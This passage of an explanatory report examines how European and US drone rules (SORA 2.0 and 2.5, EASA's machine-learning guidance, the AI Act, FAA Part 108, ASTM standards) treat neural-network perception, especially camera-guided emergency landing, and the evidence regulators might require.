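|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class (1 to 8) | Drone's size and impact energy, population below | 6 |
| Air risk class (a to d) | Type of airspace | c |
| Reductions for mitigations | Accepted ways to lower the risk | None |
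| Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) | Final ground and air risk classes | 5 |
| Safety objectives | SAIL | All apply, most at a high level |

The version of SORA they used offered three ways to lower the ground risk class, and none suited this drone:

- M1 reduces the number of people at risk. The operator has to show before the flight that few people will be near the route, but a city route crosses busy roads and crowded places.
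- M2 softens the impact, for instance with a parachute, but that doesn't remove the danger of landing on a busy road.
- M3 is an emergency response plan, such as clearing people from the area. On a busy road, the danger arises almost at once, so a plan comes too late to lower the class. Without an adequate plan, though, the ground risk class rises to 7 and the SAIL to 6.

Camera-guided emergency landing most resembles M1 because it also keeps the drone away from people. But M1 relied on studies done before takeoff and did not provide for choosing a landing site from live images.

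The official SAIL scale runs from 1 to 6, not from 1 to 7 as Guerin and colleagues describe it. This is true of both the version they used, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019), and the current one. The medical drone's level 5 is therefore the second highest, and without a response plan it would be at level 6, the highest. This slightly strengthens their argument that the evidence required could make such flights prohibitively expensive.

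Credit for emergency landing would have lowered this drone's SAIL by only one level, however good the landing system was. In SORA's table, ground risk class 5 and air risk class c give SAIL 4, and lowering the ground risk further makes no difference while the air risk stays at c.

### Proposed criteria for a landing system

Guerin and colleagues proposed a new form of M1 that would give credit for landing sites chosen during the flight. SORA rates each mitigation by its integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how strong the evidence of that reduction is), so they wrote criteria for both.

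| Level | What the landing system must do | What evidence the operator must have |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Choose sites without high-risk areas, and work in the actual city, season, time of day and flight height | The operator's own declaration |
| Medium | Also allow for wind, delays, the drone's performance and single failures | Tests on public datasets and on local video that the authority has verified, plus a runtime monitor for any learned function |
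| High | Same as medium | Validation by a competent outside party, in a wide range of light and weather |

A site with people on it could still qualify if the drone had a proven way to soften the impact. Guerin and colleagues suggest collecting the local video beforehand by flying a small drone with the same camera over the area.

The existing M1 criteria start with a buffer at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground. A drone flying at 120 metres therefore needs at least 120 metres on each side of its route, and few city streets have that much room. The proposed criteria would replace this buffer with a margin that depends on how far the drone might drift.

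The proposal's main weakness is that it specifies no failure rate. An operator could claim "extensive" validation after 60 test landings or after 30,000, although the two support very different conclusions about rare misses. The criteria also don't specify how many of the network's errors the runtime monitor must catch.

### Does SORA 2.5 give credit for camera-guided landing?

JARUS released version 2.5 of SORA in May 2024 (*SORA v2.5 Main Body*, 2024). EASA adopted it in September 2025, aiming to simplify the process while maintaining safety. The table shows how many points each mitigation subtracts from the ground risk class, according to Norway's Civil Aviation Authority.

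| Mitigation | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1(A): buildings shelter people | −1 | −2 | – |
| M1(B): restrictions on the operation | – | −1 | −2 |
| M1(C): observation of the ground during flight | −1 | – | – |
| M2: softer impact | – | −1 | −2 |

These credits no longer include an emergency response plan. The new M1(C) comes closest to what Guerin and colleagues wanted, because it gives credit for something that happens during the flight. But the UK CAA's *M1C*, the British version of the text, requires a procedure for members of the remote crew to observe. A network that chooses a landing site by itself after the radio link fails doesn't meet that requirement.

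M2 doesn't fit a landing system either. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2024), a proposal for how to achieve the high level of M2, assumes that the operator has already lost control of the flight. A landing system lowers the probability of hitting a person, but the document rules out arguments based on that probability because the ground risk class already includes it.

Camera-guided landing without human observation therefore still has no standard credit. An operator can propose a different way of meeting the law, but must convince the authority that it reduces the risk.

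That could be hard even with a very good network. UK CAA's *M2* equates the high level with a risk reduction of about 99%, or a factor of 100, and the Norwegian table gives two points for it, so one point corresponds to a tenfold reduction. In an invented example, a landing system finds a safe site in 95% of the emergencies in which the drone can still steer, but the drone can steer in only 70% of all failures. If the other landings are as dangerous as before, the remaining risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about a third of the original. Even a perfect landing system would earn one point only if the drone could still steer in at least 90% of its failures. The credit therefore depends on the motors, the flight controller and the battery as much as on the network.

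The United Kingdom's version of SORA took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). Under this version, a SAIL mark certificate lets an operator rely on evidence from the drone's designer. For the high level of M2, the UK CAA requires the operator to show that the planned flight stays within the flight envelope the designer considered. A similar rule would suit neural networks, but the envelope would have to cover light, weather and ground surfaces as well as the way the drone flies.

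### EASA's learning assurance

SORA assesses the operation, while separate EASA guidance covers how developers build and check a machine-learning component. In conventional software, engineers write requirements, write code to meet them and test the code against each requirement. A segmentation network has no line of code that defines a road, because it learned from labelled images. EASA therefore adds steps for the data and the training, and calls the process learning assurance. It published the current guidance, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, in March 2024. A network that chooses landing sites would go through the process roughly as follows.

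The developer starts with the operational domain, which is the range of heights, light, weather and terrain in which the whole landing system must work. The developer then derives ranges for the network from this domain and adds properties of the camera image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The network's ranges may be narrower than the system's. If the drone may fly in rain but the network works only in dry weather, the drone needs another way to land in rain. One range can also depend on another. For example, the permitted speed might be 10 metres a second in sunlight but only 2 at dusk, to limit motion blur.

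The requirements for the network must also include detecting out-of-distribution inputs, checking that the drone is still within the permitted ranges, and recording data. Developers therefore have to plan for runtime monitoring from the start.

The developer then has to set requirements for the data, specifying the accuracy and resolution of the images, how people should label them, and how to trace each image from its origin to its final use. The data must be safe from corruption, relevant to the period in which the drone will fly, and representative of the operational domain. The developer also has to state how independent the test images are of the training images. Several problems described earlier would come up at this step, including test images that show the same places as the training images and a labelling firm that marks paths as grass.

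EASA's guidance is hardest to satisfy on dataset completeness, because the agency's own MLEAP study found no direct way to measure it.

The developer then trains the network and checks its generalisation and robustness. If the network falls short, the developer may have to go back and collect more data or narrow the operational domain, and EASA expects this kind of repetition.

After training, the developer moves the network to the drone's computer, often in a compressed form whose outputs can differ slightly from the original's. The developer therefore needs to test the converted network and then the complete system. The complete system may run much more slowly than the network alone, as SafeLand does.

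Once the drone is in service, its recordings let the developer track the network's performance, engineers update the safety assessment, and investigators find out what happened in an accident. Such recordings might have shown whether the Amazon drones' sensors detected the crane in Arizona. EASA also wants developers to look for drift, a gradual change in the conditions the network operates in. For example, new building materials could make a city's roofs look less like those in the training images.

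Issue 2 of EASA's paper covers only Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person who oversees them. A landing system that a remote pilot can watch and override would probably count as Level 2. If the radio link has failed and the drone chooses a site alone, the same software is closer to Level 3, advanced automation. EASA left Level 3 to the next issue, so the current guidance doesn't fully cover one of the situations in which a drone most needs to land itself.

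### What is binding in Europe?

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EU Regulations 2019/947 and 2019/945 on drones | Binding law |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Binding law, but reaches drones through aviation rules |
| SORA 2.5 | Accepted way to comply with the law, not the only one |
| Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA says is not definitive |
| Concept Paper proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Draft |
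| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, November 2025 | Draft rules on trustworthy AI |
| Second proposal, adapting the rules for individual areas of aviation | Planned |

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these apply to drones only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that lawmakers have to take them into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to turn the requirements into detailed aviation specifications.

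The draft specifications are meant for all of aviation. EASA also plans to change the rules for particular areas, and its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking, lists both drone regulations among those to be amended. Until then, EASA can refer to Issue 2 in a particular certification project, and a drone developer can use it to prepare for an approval, though following it doesn't guarantee one.

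EASA (2026) describes proposed Issue 3 as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft adds Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

Older requirements can remain in use for years after new ones appear. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced SORA 2.5 but kept SORA 2.0, which dates from 2019, in force. Norway accepted new applications under SORA 2.0 until 31 March 2026, according to CAA Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), and its authorisations last two years. Some Norwegian operators could therefore fly under SORA 2.0 until 2028.

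### The United States

The FAA published draft rules for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. As of 3 December 2026, it had not issued the final version. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the text had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Until now, operators have relied on a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions", according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* from the drone industry association AUVSI.

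The final rule will probably be similar to the draft. In July 2026, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the public version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

Drones would need technology to detect aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, and would have to give way to those aircraft. A radio receiver can detect the broadcasts without a camera or a neural network. Crewed aircraft that aren't broadcasting would usually have to give way to the drone. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists the exceptions: aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), and flights over the most densely populated areas.

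In that controlled airspace and over those populated areas, a drone would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Cameras and learned detectors could help, but the ViSafe camera system usually failed against the kind of cluttered background found in cities.

The draft would also relax the duty to detect other aircraft within 50 feet (15 metres) of structures. *Part 108*, from the helicopter operators' association VAI, objects that a small sample of its members flies more than 25,000 hours a year that close to structures. Both drones and helicopters may need to fly there, for example to inspect power lines.

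The requirements for fixed obstacles are less specific. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says operators would have to identify and mitigate any hazards along the route, but it does not require a particular sensor or detection distance. An operator might try to meet this duty with surveys instead of onboard perception, although Amazon's surveys in Arizona did not prevent the crane collisions.

Under Part 108, manufacturers would test their drones against standards agreed by industry and accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. The fact sheet lists no separate requirements for neural networks, so a learned obstacle detector would presumably be treated like any other part of the aircraft. This avoids different rules for a camera and a radar that do the same job. But the approach depends heavily on how strict the standards are. A network with a rare but dangerous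 error could easily pass a standard that requires only a few hundred successful tests.

Manufacturers would have to keep test data, safety data from service, and records of each drone's configuration, which would help investigators establish which version of a network was flying. Operators would report unplanned landings, losses of control and property damage above $500. These reports would cover a false alarm that made a drone land early, but not a failure to detect a pedestrian if the drone happened to land safely a few metres away.

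### Industry standards

EASA and the FAA both expect standards bodies to supply much of the technical detail. For machine learning, the main project is a joint process standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was unfinished when EASA published Issue 2. EASA intended to use this work to refine how developers show that their data is good enough, and it wanted industry standards to define the parameters of a network's operational domain. These gaps affect drone perception more than most uses of AI, because all the possible appearances of a lawn are far harder to describe with a few numbers than a radio signal is.

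Two ASTM International standards deal with what the finished system does. F3269 covers runtime assurance, in which a monitor can switch control to a simpler fallback, as in the taxiing aircraft described earlier. Runtime assurance works well when engineers can define a safe limit in numbers, such as a minimum height. For landing, however, the monitor would have to recognise a road that the network had missed, so it would need perception too.

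F3442 covers systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. It uses a risk ratio, which is the number of dangerous encounters with the system divided by the number without it. In the ViSafe simulations, every pair of aircraft would have come too close without avoidance, so a similar calculation gives 0.10 for aircraft above the horizon and 0.91 for those below. These aren't official scores, because the standard uses its own distances and mix of encounters. The mix matters because equal numbers of both kinds would average about 0.5, which would hide that the system barely helped below the horizon.

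The risk ratio also applies in the same way to a neural network, a radar or a human observer. This suits regulators who want to leave the choice of technology open, and it gives learned perception a clear target. F3442 doesn't help with landing sites, and the sources above contain no comparable measure for them.

### Has anyone approved learned perception?

The best-documented case is an assurance exercise, not an approval. EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company, on a system that uses a neural network to guide a landing aircraft by sight. Issue 2 of the Concept Paper includes the system as a worked example, along with a Boeing project on automatic taxiing. EASA says it applied its guidelines only partially to these examples, to test whether developers can meet the objectives.

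The landing example is also easier than a drone's emergency landing. Runways have standard markings and known positions, and a landing aircraft approaches them from a narrow range of angles. A drone looking for an emergency site has to judge lawns, car parks and roofs it has never seen.

Authorities have approved drones that carry perception systems, such as Amazon's MK30, which delivers parcels with the FAA's permission. But approval of the whole operation doesn't show that the FAA examined how accurate the perception is, because the safety case may rest on other measures, such as route surveys and limits on where the drone may fly.

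### How much evidence is reasonable?

Process evidence, the kind EASA's guidance represents, helps because testing alone can't cover everything a camera might see. Records of the data, labels and training let an outsider find faults that a test using data from the same source would miss. But two teams could follow every step and still produce networks with very different miss rates, so the process also has to produce measured results.

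Others would rather limit the harm a network can do. The criteria from Guerin and colleagues require a monitor for anything above the lowest level of assurance, because nobody can fully specify what a learned model should do. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that AUVSI wants regulators to recognise several layers of protection, including virtual boundaries and parachutes. Engineers can test a parachute thoroughly without understanding the network. But these safeguards leave some dangers in place. For example, a virtual boundary around a city doesn't separate its lawns from its streets.

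The two approaches are compatible, and EASA combines them to some extent. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA argues that the evidence for a system should match how much people rely on it. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone independently checks all of its output. This exemption could apply to a labelled map if a surveyor checks every label before a flight, but not to an emergency landing.

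Many operators think the burden is already too high. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* quotes Lisa Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, complaining of a "labyrinth of ill-suited regulations" written for crewed aircraft. Some commenters on Part 108 told the FAA that the equipment for detecting non-broadcasting aircraft would be prohibitively expensive and had unproven safety value. The ViSafe results give some support to the doubt about safety value, at least for cameras.

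But the industry is divided. According to Ambrose, Amazon wants Part 108 to require every drone to detect and avoid other aircraft, partly because the same equipment helps with birds, kites and unexpected obstacles. Wing, a rival delivery company, opposes requiring drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, because the equipment would add weight and complexity without always improving safety. Each position fits the company's commercial interests, since Amazon's drones already have such a system and a requirement would cost Amazon less than it would cost a competitor whose drones don't.

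Pilots of crewed aircraft object instead to a rule that would make paragliders and balloons give way to drones. These aircraft often can't carry a position transmitter or move aside quickly, so they would be left relying on equipment that drone operators may not have to install. AOPA, the pilots' association, cites the crane collisions in its comments to question drones' collision-avoidance technology. Investigators haven't established whether that technology failed in Arizona or was never meant to detect a crane. If it failed, Part 108 needs a stricter performance standard; otherwise, the rule needs to specify which obstacles a drone must be able to detect for itself.
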